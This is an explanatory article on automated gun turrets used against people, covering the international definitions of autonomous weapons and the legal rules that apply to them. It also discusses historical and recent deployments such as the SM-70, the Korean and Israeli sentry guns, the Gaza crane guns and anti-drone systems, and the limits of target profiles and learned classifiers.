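# Automated gun turrets in political and sectarian conflict: selecting people as targets, non-lethal and lethal use, and international restrictions

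## What an automated turret is and which law applies to it

An automated turret is a gun or launcher on a powered mount that uses sensors to find and follow targets. When the sensors detect something in the area, the mount keeps the barrel on it, and either a person or the weapon's own program triggers the shot. Navies have long used such weapons against incoming missiles, which fly too fast for a human gunner. The dispute is about using them against people at a border, around a base, or along the line between two hostile communities, where a person in view may be a gunman, a stone-thrower or a resident going home.

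An automated turret finds and follows targets by itself, but the word "automated" does not specify whether a person or the machine decides to fire, which is the question that matters most legally. An autonomous weapon is one that, once somebody has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Some automated turrets are autonomous weapons and some are not, and a single machine can switch between the two. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a report by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of the American Patriot missile system. It has a manual mode, in which a human operator engages the target that the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone.

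With a remote-controlled gun, a person decides every shot from a distance, usually by watching a screen. The gun is also an automated turret if it tracks targets automatically, but not if the operator has to steer the barrel by hand. A landmine has no mount and does not track anyone. It explodes once, when the victim sets it off, and the person who laid it has usually left by then. Because no operator has to act, some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, as the SIPRI report notes. The main difference between an armed drone and a turret is that the drone can travel to look for people, whereas the turret covers only the ground around the spot where it is installed. This is true whether a remote pilot decides the drone's strikes or the drone completes an attack by itself.

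Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, distinguishes weapons that apply force in response to a sensor reading from weapons for which a human operator sets the particular place and moment. This puts a self-firing turret in the same category as a landmine, and a remote-controlled gun in the same category as an ordinary rifle. The coalition adds that the older sensor-triggered weapons were mostly defensive, fixed in place, close to their operators and limited to a few types of target. A fixed position lets people learn where the gun is and lets its owners fence the ground and put up warnings, but it does not help determine which people on that ground are fighters.

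### The steps of an engagement

A turret engages a person in six steps: detect, track, classify, decide, fire and stop. It detects that something is present, then tracks it by keeping the barrel on it as it moves. To classify it, software compares the sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings that the weapon treats as indicating a target. The next step is to decide whether to shoot at this particular presence now. "Decide" is a loose word when no person does it, since the program only applies a rule that people wrote earlier, for instance to fire at a good enough match inside a certain zone. Descriptions of these weapons tend to leave out the last step, in which somebody or something has to end the firing when the person falls, surrenders or turns back, or when the classification proves wrong.

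With a human in the loop, the weapon may do the first three steps by itself, but a person must approve the shot before it fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon carries out all four steps unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part at the moment of firing.

How much control a supervisor "on the loop" has depends on how long the weapon waits before firing. If half a second passes between classification and shot, the supervisor cannot read the screen, form a doubt and press a switch before the first round leaves, and can only prevent the second. If the weapon sounds a warning and waits thirty seconds, the supervisor has something close to a veto.

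"Out of the loop" describes only the moment of firing. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari lists what people must do before they switch such a weapon on: choose the criteria that define a category of targets, build the profile, and set how close a match has to be. They cannot confirm in advance that a particular person or object is a lawful target, a step Sari calls individuation. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets but not whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a civilian van. Individuation is harder with people, because a militiaman and a civilian may look alike, while a launcher and a van do not.

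### The UN draft's definition, tried on three guns

States discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. Their working body is the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE on LAWS). Its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as weapons joined with other technology in a "functionally integrated combination". The combination must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it, all without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". The definition does not require artificial intelligence.

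Three points follow the definition. Under point A, the most important for turrets, a system still meets the definition when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Delegates had argued through 2025 over the verb "identify", which the chair dropped in May and restored in December. Critics feared that the verb would narrow the definition, and Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) that the chair added point A to address this concern. Presumably they worried that a government could say its officer had told the gun to look for an adult with a rifle, so the officer did the identifying and the gun was not autonomous. Since every turret has such an officer, the definition would then cover no turrets. Under point B, a system also stays within the definition if someone can use it to injure people or damage objects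 without killing anyone.

Delegates revised the wording before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The new version, which Sari examines closely in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), keeps the three verbs and the absence of a human operator. It describes weapons and components as "operating together" where the draft had them functionally integrated, refers to what they are "capable of" doing, and adds that the engagement must be of a kind that can kill. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the test is a system's capability, not its intended purpose or primary function. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in ICRC (2026), had called the July version workable and asked states not to weaken it. Neither version is binding, and a review conference in November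 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Still, this is the closest states have come to an agreed definition, and three hypothetical guns show what it covers.

The first gun aims itself and waits for a guard to press a button. It detects, tracks and perhaps classifies targets, but the guard engages them. The draft joins its three verbs with "and", so a gun must do all three to meet the definition. This one is an automated turret with a human in the loop, and it falls outside. If the manufacturer has also built in a setting that skips the button, the gun counts as autonomous on a literal reading of the September wording, because it is capable of engaging alone, even if the guard presses the button for every shot. A state that wants to keep its turret out of the category would then have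 to show that the gun cannot fire without the guard, which is harder than showing that it never has.

The second gun fires on anyone who crosses a line. Its owners set the line and the rule in advance, but the machine selects each person it fires on, with no human involved. Point A covers this, so the gun is an autonomous weapon, however crude its electronics.

Point A of the September text has a new second sentence that may take some turrets outside the definition, because it excludes some weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, and that a weapon choosing its own targets within a class is still covered. "Anyone who crosses" is plainly a class. The case is harder if a guard marks out the forty people now at the fence and leaves the gun to engage them, since ten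 minutes later some may have left and others may have come to fetch them home. Ireland's delegate called the second sentence a loophole for a similar reason in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, arguing that the human assessment becomes more outdated the longer a system operates.

The third gun marks a figure on the screen and fires once the operator approves, which the operator does every time within seconds. Under the wording of the draft, this gun is the same as the first, because a human intervenes before each shot, but in substance it may be closer to the second. Blanchard and Bruun describe how automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can turn a person into a "passive approver" of what the system recommends. They are writing about software that advises on targets, but the operator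 of this gun is in the same position. If the operator has approved a thousand suggestions in a row, the machine may be very accurate, or the operator may have stopped looking. The draft's definition sets no minimum for what counts as intervention, such as a number of seconds, information the operator must have, or a practical option to refuse.

The draft's requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems, and a turret with a token human operator falls outside that definition. Older law still applies to that turret. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. An operator who had a minute to look and took two seconds would have difficulty meeting that standard, however the weapon is classified.

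### War rules and police rules

Two bodies of law govern the use of force against people. The first, international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Under its rule of distinction, a party may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, so the enemy may shoot them even when they are asleep, eating or walking away, unless they are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or capture. Civilians lose their protection only through their conduct, for as long as they take a direct part in the hostilities. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and must refrain from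 attacking if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

These duties rest on people and states, never on the machine, and the delegates in Geneva wrote this into their draft. Lawyers disagree over when a person must carry them out if the gun selects its own targets. The Red Cross view, as Sari reports it, is that the attack begins when somebody switches the weapon on, and that this user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it could make, over the whole area and period, will be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found, so part of the duty must apply later, once it has found somebody. Then a human must take back control, the machine must be good enough to do the checking, or it must hold its fire. For a turret, the two views lead to much the same result. On a sealed strip of ground that only an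 attacking unit could enter, the officer who activates the gun may be able to satisfy either. On a street with a bakery, the officer cannot know in advance that everyone who comes will be a fighter, and a sensor that registers a moving adult cannot determine whether that person is one.

Human rights law binds states at all times and governs policing. Under it, a person's status does not make them a target, so police who find a known gunman asleep in bed should arrest him. The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) allow an officer to use a firearm against a person only in a few situations of grave danger, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional lethal use is permissible only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers should identify themselves and give a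 clear warning, with time for the person to heed it, unless doing so would put somebody in danger.

A gun that fires on anyone who crosses a line violates these rules almost by design, because crossing a line is not a threat to life. The person may be lost, drunk, deaf or fleeing from someone else, and firing at once leaves no time for the lesser measures that must come first. A gun that waits for an officer's command can in principle comply, if the officer can see enough to judge the threat. The Geneva definition is of limited help here, because the CCW does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances. Blanchard and Bruun also leave human rights law out of their comparison.

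### Violence that falls between the two

It is often unclear which of the two sets of rules applies to political and sectarian violence. Humanitarian law applies inside a country only when the violence is intense enough, and the armed groups organised enough, to amount to an armed conflict. In the 1995 case of Duško Tadić, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined this as protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Riots and isolated killings do not meet this test. A feud between two neighbourhoods can escalate from stone-throwing to sniping to organised assault and subside again within a month, and no official announces when the law changes. Governments also have reasons to prefer one classification. Britain treated the violence in Northern Ireland as crime and never accepted that it was an armed conflict,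 partly because doing so might have given the gunmen legitimacy.

Militiamen in political and sectarian conflicts seldom wear uniform, they live at home, and many fight on some days and work on others. Even where the law of war applies, their appearance is therefore a poor guide to their legal status. The Red Cross proposed in 2009 that a member of an armed group should be a lawful target throughout his membership only if his continuous function is to take part in the fighting, so the group's cook, fundraiser or preacher remains a civilian. Some military lawyers think this is too generous to armed groups. Both sides need to know what a person does in the organisation, which an informer may know but a sensor on a wall cannot detect.

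Courts have sometimes filled this gap with standards from policing. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006, in a case about the targeted killing of Palestinian militants, that an armed conflict was under way, but that the army may not attack a civilian who takes part in it if a less harmful means, such as arrest, is available. The European Court of Human Rights applied police standards in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army whom they believed to be about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car. The judges did not fault the soldiers, who honestly believed what their superiors had told them. By ten votes to nine, they found that the state had violated the right to life through its planning and control of the operation, in part because the planners had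 made too little allowance for their intelligence being wrong. This reasoning extends fairly easily to turrets, because the people who write a turret's firing rule have a role like that of the planners, and the gun cannot question the information they give it.

Which law applies also depends on who owns the gun. Human rights treaties bind states, which must also protect people from private killers. An armed group that is party to an armed conflict has duties under humanitarian law. A neighbourhood committee that mounts a self-firing gun on a roof in peacetime cannot invoke the law of war, and if the gun kills a passer-by, its members are subject to ordinary homicide law. A police force that took over the gun would be bound by the stricter rules for states and would have to change how the gun works before switching it on.

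## Turrets and self-firing devices used so far

Automated guns that guard an area against people are rarer than the debate about them suggests. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found only three models in their SIPRI survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and in practice all three handed control to a human operator once they had detected someone. An older and much cruder device did kill people without anyone deciding to fire at that moment.

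### The SM-70 on the inner German border

From 1970, East Germany attached about 60,000 SM-70 self-firing devices to the fence along its border with West Germany to stop its own citizens from leaving. About two and a half million people had gone west between 1949 and 1961, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). The government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 and spent the next two decades strengthening the rest of the border. It put the SM-70 on rural stretches where escape was easiest, and never on the Wall.

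The device was a fragmentation mine that went off when something pulled on a wire. Germans called it the "automatic firing device", a name that led many people in the West, including some intelligence services, to imagine a gun that could sense a person and aim. Unlike a turret, it did not track or classify a target before firing. Any pull on the wire could fire it, so deer, falling branches, snow and strong wind regularly set the devices off.

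Officials in Berlin decided that the device should fire. In 1962 the National Defence Council, a body of senior party officials, ruled that guards must arrest "border violators" or, if necessary, "annihilate" them. A 1967 service instruction gave the same two aims for laying mines. The only human decision to fire on a fugitive who reached the fence had therefore been made years earlier and in general terms.

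Berlin prosecutors attributed 33 of the 169 border deaths they counted after 12 August 1961 to mines of all kinds, according to figures reprinted by the schoolbook publisher Klett. Border troops killed the other 136, mostly with firearms. Every such count is uncertain because East Germany kept the incidents secret. One of the few mine cases that German courts examined closely shows what could follow when no human fired the weapon. A fragmentation mine wounded Wolfgang Vogler, 25, on 14 July 1974. Twenty minutes passed before guards dragged him to a lorry, and he reached a hospital two hours later and died there. Guards who shot people did not always treat them better. In 1984 they left a man they had hit at the Berlin Wall without first aid until he bled to death.

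East Germany denied that the devices existed. Michael Gartenschläger, a craftsman who had spent ten years in East German prisons before West Germany bought his release, took one from the border fence on 30 March 1976 to prove that they did. A month later he tried again at the same part of the border, and a secret police squad shot him dead. This account comes from the state archive's introduction to Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*, a secret police file on the theft.

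On 5 October 1983 Erich Honecker, the party leader, announced that East Germany would remove the devices. According to the history site Chronik der Mauer, the reason was that the CCW and its Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, were about to take effect for the country, and the protocol prohibits using such weapons against civilians. They took effect on 2 December 1983, according to the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984). Workers had removed the devices by the end of 1984 and the buried landmines by July 1985.

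The treaty cannot fully explain the removal. In its original form it covered war between states, and the two Germanys were at peace, so it probably did not oblige Honecker to take down the devices. But it did make a fence full of them embarrassing for a government that had just signed up to protect civilians from mines. Honecker had worried about appearances for years. In May 1974, according to minutes excerpted in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Einwandfreies Schussfeld gewährleisten*, he told the Defence Council that the border installations must not damage the country's reputation, and in the same speech he demanded a clear field of fire. West Germany had also made removal a condition of the closer trade ties that East Germany badly needed. Publicity, money and the treaty together brought about the removal, which none of them had done alone. It was not immediate, and a fragmentation mine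 killed Frank Mater, aged 20, on 22 March 1984, more than five months after the announcement.

After reunification, the courts had to decide who had killed these people. Heinz Kessler, the former defence minister, and his deputy Fritz Streletz had not laid any mines or fired any shots. In 1993 the Berlin Regional Court sentenced them to seven and a half and five and a half years in prison for inciting homicide. The following year the Federal Court of Justice convicted them instead of intentional homicide as indirect principals, meaning people who commit a crime through others. It reasoned that the council's decisions were a necessary condition for the orders at the border, and that both men knew others would carry those orders out. The two argued that East German law had allowed their actions. The German courts rejected this, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions in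 2001, as RFE/RL reported.

The judgments matter for any gun that fires by itself because the courts readily held people responsible for deaths in which no guard had pulled a trigger. Intent was easy to establish because the council wanted fugitives stopped even at the cost of their lives. If an official installs a turret expecting it to harm only armed attackers and it harms someone else, a prosecutor would probably have to argue negligence or recklessness instead.

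### Three sentry guns and what their buyers wanted

The next generation of devices could aim. Samsung finished developing the SGR-A1 in South Korea in 2006, followed by the Israeli company Rafael with Sentry Tech in 2007 and the South Korean firm DODAAM with the Super aEgis II in 2010. South Korea and Israel wanted the guns for their borders, and in 2017 they were the only countries making them.

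Boulanin and Verbruggen found that all three guns recognise people chiefly by heat and movement, and so cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The SGR-A1 could reportedly also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, and the Super aEgis II could reportedly sense explosives under clothing. Neither feature would help establish whether somebody belongs to an armed group, since both detect only what a person is doing or carrying at that moment. DODAAM was also said to be working on software to distinguish friend from foe by uniform, which is of little use where fighters do not wear uniforms. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" described the guns better than the usual name, because the automation was mostly used for surveillance.

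The SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech alerted an operator when they detected a person, and the operator took over. The operator could speak to the person through the gun's audio equipment, give a warning, and see how the person reacted before deciding whether to fire. Each SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. This arrangement is called having a human in the loop, and here the operator had more information than someone who is only asked to approve or reject a target.

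Accounts of the SGR-A1 often place it inside the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Boulanin and Verbruggen of SIPRI write that no gun of this kind has ever stood there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. South Korea tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017. The mistake probably goes back to news stories such as a 2010 one in the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, whose headline had the robots deployed "on" the zone, which could mean anywhere along its edge. The armistice alone doesn't prove the gun was never inside, since both Koreas have kept armed guard posts there despite it. Still, the SGR-A1 is poor evidence that killer robots already patrol Korea, because it has been retired, waited for an operator before firing and, according to SIPRI, never stood in the zone.

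The Super aEgis II came closest to an autonomous weapon against people. DODAAM designed it to carry out every step of an engagement by itself, including a spoken challenge to whoever it had detected. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company rebuilt it with three modes, which put the human in, on or out of the loop. Lawyers disagree over whether anybody could lawfully use the out-of-the-loop mode, for example in a strip that civilians cannot enter. DODAAM said that every customer had kept a human in the loop, who has to unlock the gun and then fire it by hand.

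This is a rare case of customers asking for less automation than the manufacturer offered, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. It rests on the manufacturer's word, and the owner can change the gun's mode without anybody outside noticing. The known export customers, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, bought the gun to protect air bases and other important sites, where the person most likely to wander into its view is an employee. A buyer that expects mistakes to harm its own staff has a stronger reason to keep a human at the trigger than a government or militia that points the same gun at a hostile neighbourhood.

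### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel used its guns most, on the border of Gaza, a territory with more than two million inhabitants. From 2007 it put Sentry Tech machine guns in towers along the border fence. The army's name for the system translates roughly as "see-shoot". Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* described how observers watching the border from a command centre activated the guns. The observers were mostly young women doing military service, and Cook (2010), in *Remote-controlled killing*, compared their joystick to a games console's. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* noted that, "for now", a human still had to activate and fire the gun.

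The record of who died is poor. *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, reported that the guns had killed dozens of Palestinians by 2010 and called all of them terrorists. It did not name them or give any way to check the claim, and Palestinians also farmed land near the fence in those years. Video could show the operators that someone was approaching, but seldom whether that person belonged to an armed group.

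On 7 October 2023, before attacking the towns, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the system's communication towers, surveillance centres and remote-controlled guns, while snipers shot out the cameras, according to officials and soldiers quoted in The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*. Fighters then broke through the barrier in about 30 places within minutes, PBS reported, and more than 1,500 of them crossed. They killed over 1,200 people, most of them civilians. The guns and their towers had stood in fixed positions for years, where anybody could study them, so they were predictable to attackers as well as to residents.

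The drones hit "some" of the turrets, according to the Middle East Institute, but the guns at Netiv HaAsara, a village close to the fence, worked. One operator there killed a double-digit number of attackers trying to storm the village, according to the army inquiry described in Ynet's *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians*. That sector had four remote-controlled guns but only one working control station, so the operator had to choose between them. Three men who had flown in on motorised paragliders still murdered 17 people in the village, and the 37 soldiers there failed to stop them.

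Four guns that fired by themselves would not have had to wait for one operator at the single control station, which is a fair argument for autonomous turrets during that hour. But autonomy would not have helped the guns that drones had already knocked out, and it could have endangered unarmed people. Shortly after noon, seven unarmed looters walked into the same village, stole money and jewellery, and were caught after a short chase. A gun that fired at everyone coming from that direction would have fired at them just as it would have at the gunmen that morning.

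The larger failure was that the army relied on the barrier instead of soldiers. Its commanders had moved troops to the West Bank and believed that few soldiers needed to guard the border in person. The Netiv HaAsara inquiry also blamed overreliance on barriers and technology. The General Staff's investigations concluded that the fence had marked the border, delayed intruders and given warning, as intended. However, the army had come to treat it as impassable. In November 2026 Israel began to improve the fence. The five measures listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* include stronger gates, openings for troops and defences against drones, but no new guns.

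A ceasefire in October 2025 left Israeli troops in part of Gaza behind a boundary known as the yellow line, and in June 2026 the army set up cranes carrying cameras and machine guns there. Field researchers for the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026) described the cranes as a permanent means of firing on civilians. The group counted cranes at 23 locations, and some are remotely operated, according to The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel*. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said that a shot from a crane gun had hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, said the cranes fired "randomly and almost continuously". *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) reported that residents now avoid rooftops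 and limit their movements in the open.

The word "automatic" in that headline may mean only that these are machine guns. Carroll (2026) calls all the guns remotely operated in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*. If that is right, a soldier decides on every shot.

How much judgment that decision involves depends on the soldier's orders. The military says it fires on people it believes to be militants threatening its troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some soldiers say they do not always know whom they are firing on and have orders to kill anyone who crosses the line. It also reported that the army had marked the line inconsistently and that children were among the dead. These soldiers may not have been the ones operating the cranes. But an operator under such an order applies the same rule as a gun programmed to fire on anyone who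 crosses, and adds little except the possibility of disobeying. The UN human rights office said that about a third of the Palestinians killed since the truce had died near the line, and that if troops are shooting civilians merely for approaching it, the killings are unlawful and are war crimes, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Raises Alarm over Israel's Killings of Gazans Near Armistice Line* reported. Most deaths since the ceasefire came from airstrikes and drone strikes, so the cranes account for a limited part of the toll.

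### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

On 27 November 2020, a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons programme, in his car east of Tehran. There was also confusion over how much of this attack was automated. A senior commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said soon afterwards that the gun had used artificial intelligence and picked out Fakhrizadeh's face. If that were true, it would have been an autonomous weapon by almost any definition.

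The New York Times published a different account in September 2021, based on interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials. It reported that Israeli agents had placed the gun by the road, and that an operator in another country watched through its cameras, identified Fakhrizadeh and fired. The software adjusted the aim for the connection delay and for movement, but it did not choose the target or when to fire. Iranian officials had a reason to prefer the story of an intelligent weapon, since it made a serious security failure look less avoidable. By the newspaper's account, the gun was a remote-controlled weapon with automated help in aiming, and responsibility lies, as usual, with the people who planned the killing and the person who fired.

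The shots fired at Fakhrizadeh missed his wife, who was sitting beside him, because the planners already knew exactly whom they were looking for, in which car and on which road. Supporters of automated aiming can cite this as evidence that it spares bystanders, but an operator watching a street between two hostile neighbourhoods has no such information about the people who appear there.

### Guns bought to shoot down drones

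Most of the recent demand for automated turrets comes from the spread of cheap attack drones. By October 2026, Ukraine had installed 12 turrets that spot Russian drones with cameras and shoot them down with machine guns under AI control, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026). In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun made by Allen Control Systems, for a mobile air defence system. The first contract was worth $6.2 million, and the US Army and Navy were already deploying versions of the gun. Armies want these guns largely to save money, because they have been firing missiles that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at drones that cost very little.

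Bullfrog finds, identifies and tracks targets by itself, but an operator must approve each shot. The company sells it as a defence against drones, but its promotional video shows the gun switching from aerial to ground targets. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reported no visible software safeguard against targeting people. The video is weak evidence of what the software permits, though it is better evidence of what the company thinks its customers would like to see.

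The case for automating most of a turret's work is much stronger against drones than against people. A drone, like the missiles that naval turrets shoot down, can arrive within seconds and has nobody on board. A guard usually has minutes to assess a person walking towards a fence, who may turn out to be a child. Once a gun can track both, the need to stop drones can justify buying one that somebody later aims at people.

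Armies own many weapons with more than one use. A soldier can fire an ordinary machine gun at a drone or at a person, and nobody proposes to ban it for that reason. Troops who defend a vehicle against drones may also have to defend it against infantry, and a gun that could not aim at the ground would leave them exposed. As long as a person looks at each target and approves each shot, Bullfrog raises the same legal questions as any other remote-controlled gun.

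An operator who has spent months approving every shot at drones within a second or two, because hesitating meant being hit, will decide just as quickly when a person first appears on the screen. Separate rules for drones and people would help, such as a compulsory delay and a second person's approval before the gun can fire at anyone on the ground.

Such rules would be hard for outsiders to check. With the SM-70, one man could take a device off the fence and show publicly what it was. A modern turret that shoots only at drones may differ from one that shoots at people only in its software and orders, and the owner can change both overnight. The capability test in the Geneva definition would help with a gun that can fire on its own and track people, even if its owners had used it only against drones, but people living within sight of the gun would still not know which setting was in use.

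## How a turret comes to treat a person as a target

A turret that selects its own targets fires based only on whether its sensor readings match a target profile. Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for Article 36, a British organisation concerned with weapons and the law, distinguishes the things that match a profile from the things the weapon's owners want to hit. A landmine's profile is weight on a plate. Its owners want to hit enemy soldiers, but a farmer matches the profile just as well. An anti-vehicle mine needs far more weight, so people on foot don't set it off, but a bus can.

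According to the paper, a narrow profile excludes some of the people the owners want to hit. A broad profile includes people they never meant to hit, so they have to compensate by limiting where and when the weapon is switched on.

No sensor can measure whether somebody is a fighter, so every profile relies on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for that status. In Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels*, the presenter says that a machine detects a pattern that somebody has programmed it to label a target, rather than recognising a person as another human would.

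### Four kinds of profile

Target profiles for people differ in what the turret's owners must believe about a match for firing to make sense: that a person is present, that the person looks a certain way, that the person is a particular named individual, or that the person probably belongs to a hostile organisation.

A presence profile is the simplest kind. The sensor measures something like heat or movement, as the South Korean and Israeli sentry guns mostly did. The owners have closed the area, so they assume that anyone in it is hostile, solely because of where the person is. They are wrong when someone enters for another reason, such as to reach a field on the far side. Something other than a person can also trigger the gun, as deer did with the SM-70. The advantage of a presence profile is that the officer who switches on the gun can hardly misunderstand it. The gun will fire at everybody,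 and even an officer who would refuse to give that order aloud knows that switching on the gun amounts to giving it.

An appearance profile requires the person to look a certain way, for instance to wear a uniform or carry a weapon. The software infers from camera images what the person is wearing or holding, and the owners infer from this what kind of person it is. Both inferences can fail. *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a briefing by the British charity Privacy International, reports that even the most advanced militaries have difficulty distinguishing a walking cane from a gun, or establishing that a disabled person's assistive device is harmless. Better cameras and software should reduce such mistakes, but they do not protect a hunter, or a shopkeeper guarding his stock, who really is carrying a rifle. Where fighters wear no uniform, the owners may also be tempted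 to target people for signs that they belong to a particular community instead of signs that they are fighting, which is a separate wrong even if the software reads those signs correctly.

A named-person profile requires the face in front of the gun to match a photograph on a list. The software measures how similar the two pictures are, and its owners infer from the score that they show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software, and its guide *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities. A score of 95 therefore does not mean that an operator can be 95% certain of the match.

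Longer lists also produce more false matches. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against photographs of 500 known cheats. Its software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. Each visitor is compared with all 500 photographs and so has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, which gives the casino about five false alarms a day. With 5,000 photographs and the same settings it would get about fifty, although some algorithms avoid this increase.

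False matches do harm even when a police officer decides how to act on them. By March 2026, face recognition errors had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Police could release her, but a lethal shot cannot be undone. Even a correct match is not enough to justify a shot. The name may be on the list because of a rumour, the person may have left the armed group years ago, and police rules call for arresting a wanted man who is walking past, not shooting him.

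Software uses a membership profile to infer from traces of behaviour, such as patterns of communication or movement, that a person probably belongs to a hostile organisation. Nobody can check this inference by looking at the person. Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers writing on the Red Cross's blog, give the example of a system designed to treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Software that infers hostile intent from someone's face or bearing is no better a basis for targeting, and Privacy International calls such systems deeply unreliable even in controlled settings.

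A gun on a wall cannot gather most of this information. Another system would probably produce a list of suspects and the gun would look for their faces, which combines the errors of both. If four in five names belong on the list and nine in ten matches are correct, about 72% of the people the gun identifies would be members of the organisation. Even a correctly identified member may be the group's cook, whom the Red Cross regards as a civilian. Privacy International, citing press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended targets in Gaza, argues that more data can multiply the number of targets without making their selection more precise.

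### Whose idea of an enemy

Engineers can write a presence profile as a simple rule. For more ambitious profiles, they often use a learned classifier, a program that derives its rule from examples people have labelled, say as "fighter" or "not a fighter". The program learns to reproduce these labels and cannot check whether the people in the examples really were fighters, so it learns the labellers' idea of an enemy, including any mistakes they made.

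People who label training images seldom disagree about what a tank is, but when an armed group wears no uniform they have to guess who belongs to it, and their guesses are systematically biased. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025, gives the example of news coverage that shows more pictures of dark-skinned than of white terrorists. A system trained on such pictures may be more inclined to classify Black people as threats, even if nobody involved intended it.

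A classifier can single out an ethnic or religious group even if its labels leave out ethnicity and religion. SIPRI warns that these systems can find correlations their designers did not intend. In a segregated town, communities live in different places and may gather at different times, so a classifier that uses location and time can end up singling out one of them.

Testing may not reveal the problem. If the testers compare the program's answers with more labels from the same people, a score of 95% means only that the program agrees with those people 95% of the time. Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If a unit records everyone its gun hits as a fighter, and somebody later uses those records as examples, the people hit by mistake become examples of fighters.

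The officer in charge may also not know what makes a gun with a learned profile fire. The screen may say "fighter" when the pattern behind the label could be a way of walking or a kind of bag. In his outline for regulation, Moyes (2019) gives this as a reason to prohibit some learned profiles, because a commander who does not know which conditions trigger the force cannot meaningfully control it. Nobody knows exactly why an experienced sentry becomes suspicious either, but a court can question the sentry, and one sentry's odd habits do not spread to every post on the border.

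### Ten thousand people at a checkpoint

Even a classifier that has learned the correct definition of an enemy will make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how rare fighters are. Suppose 10,000 people pass a checkpoint, 10 of whom are fighters, and a system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 9 of the 10 fighters and about 100 other people, so only about one in twelve of the people it flags is a fighter.

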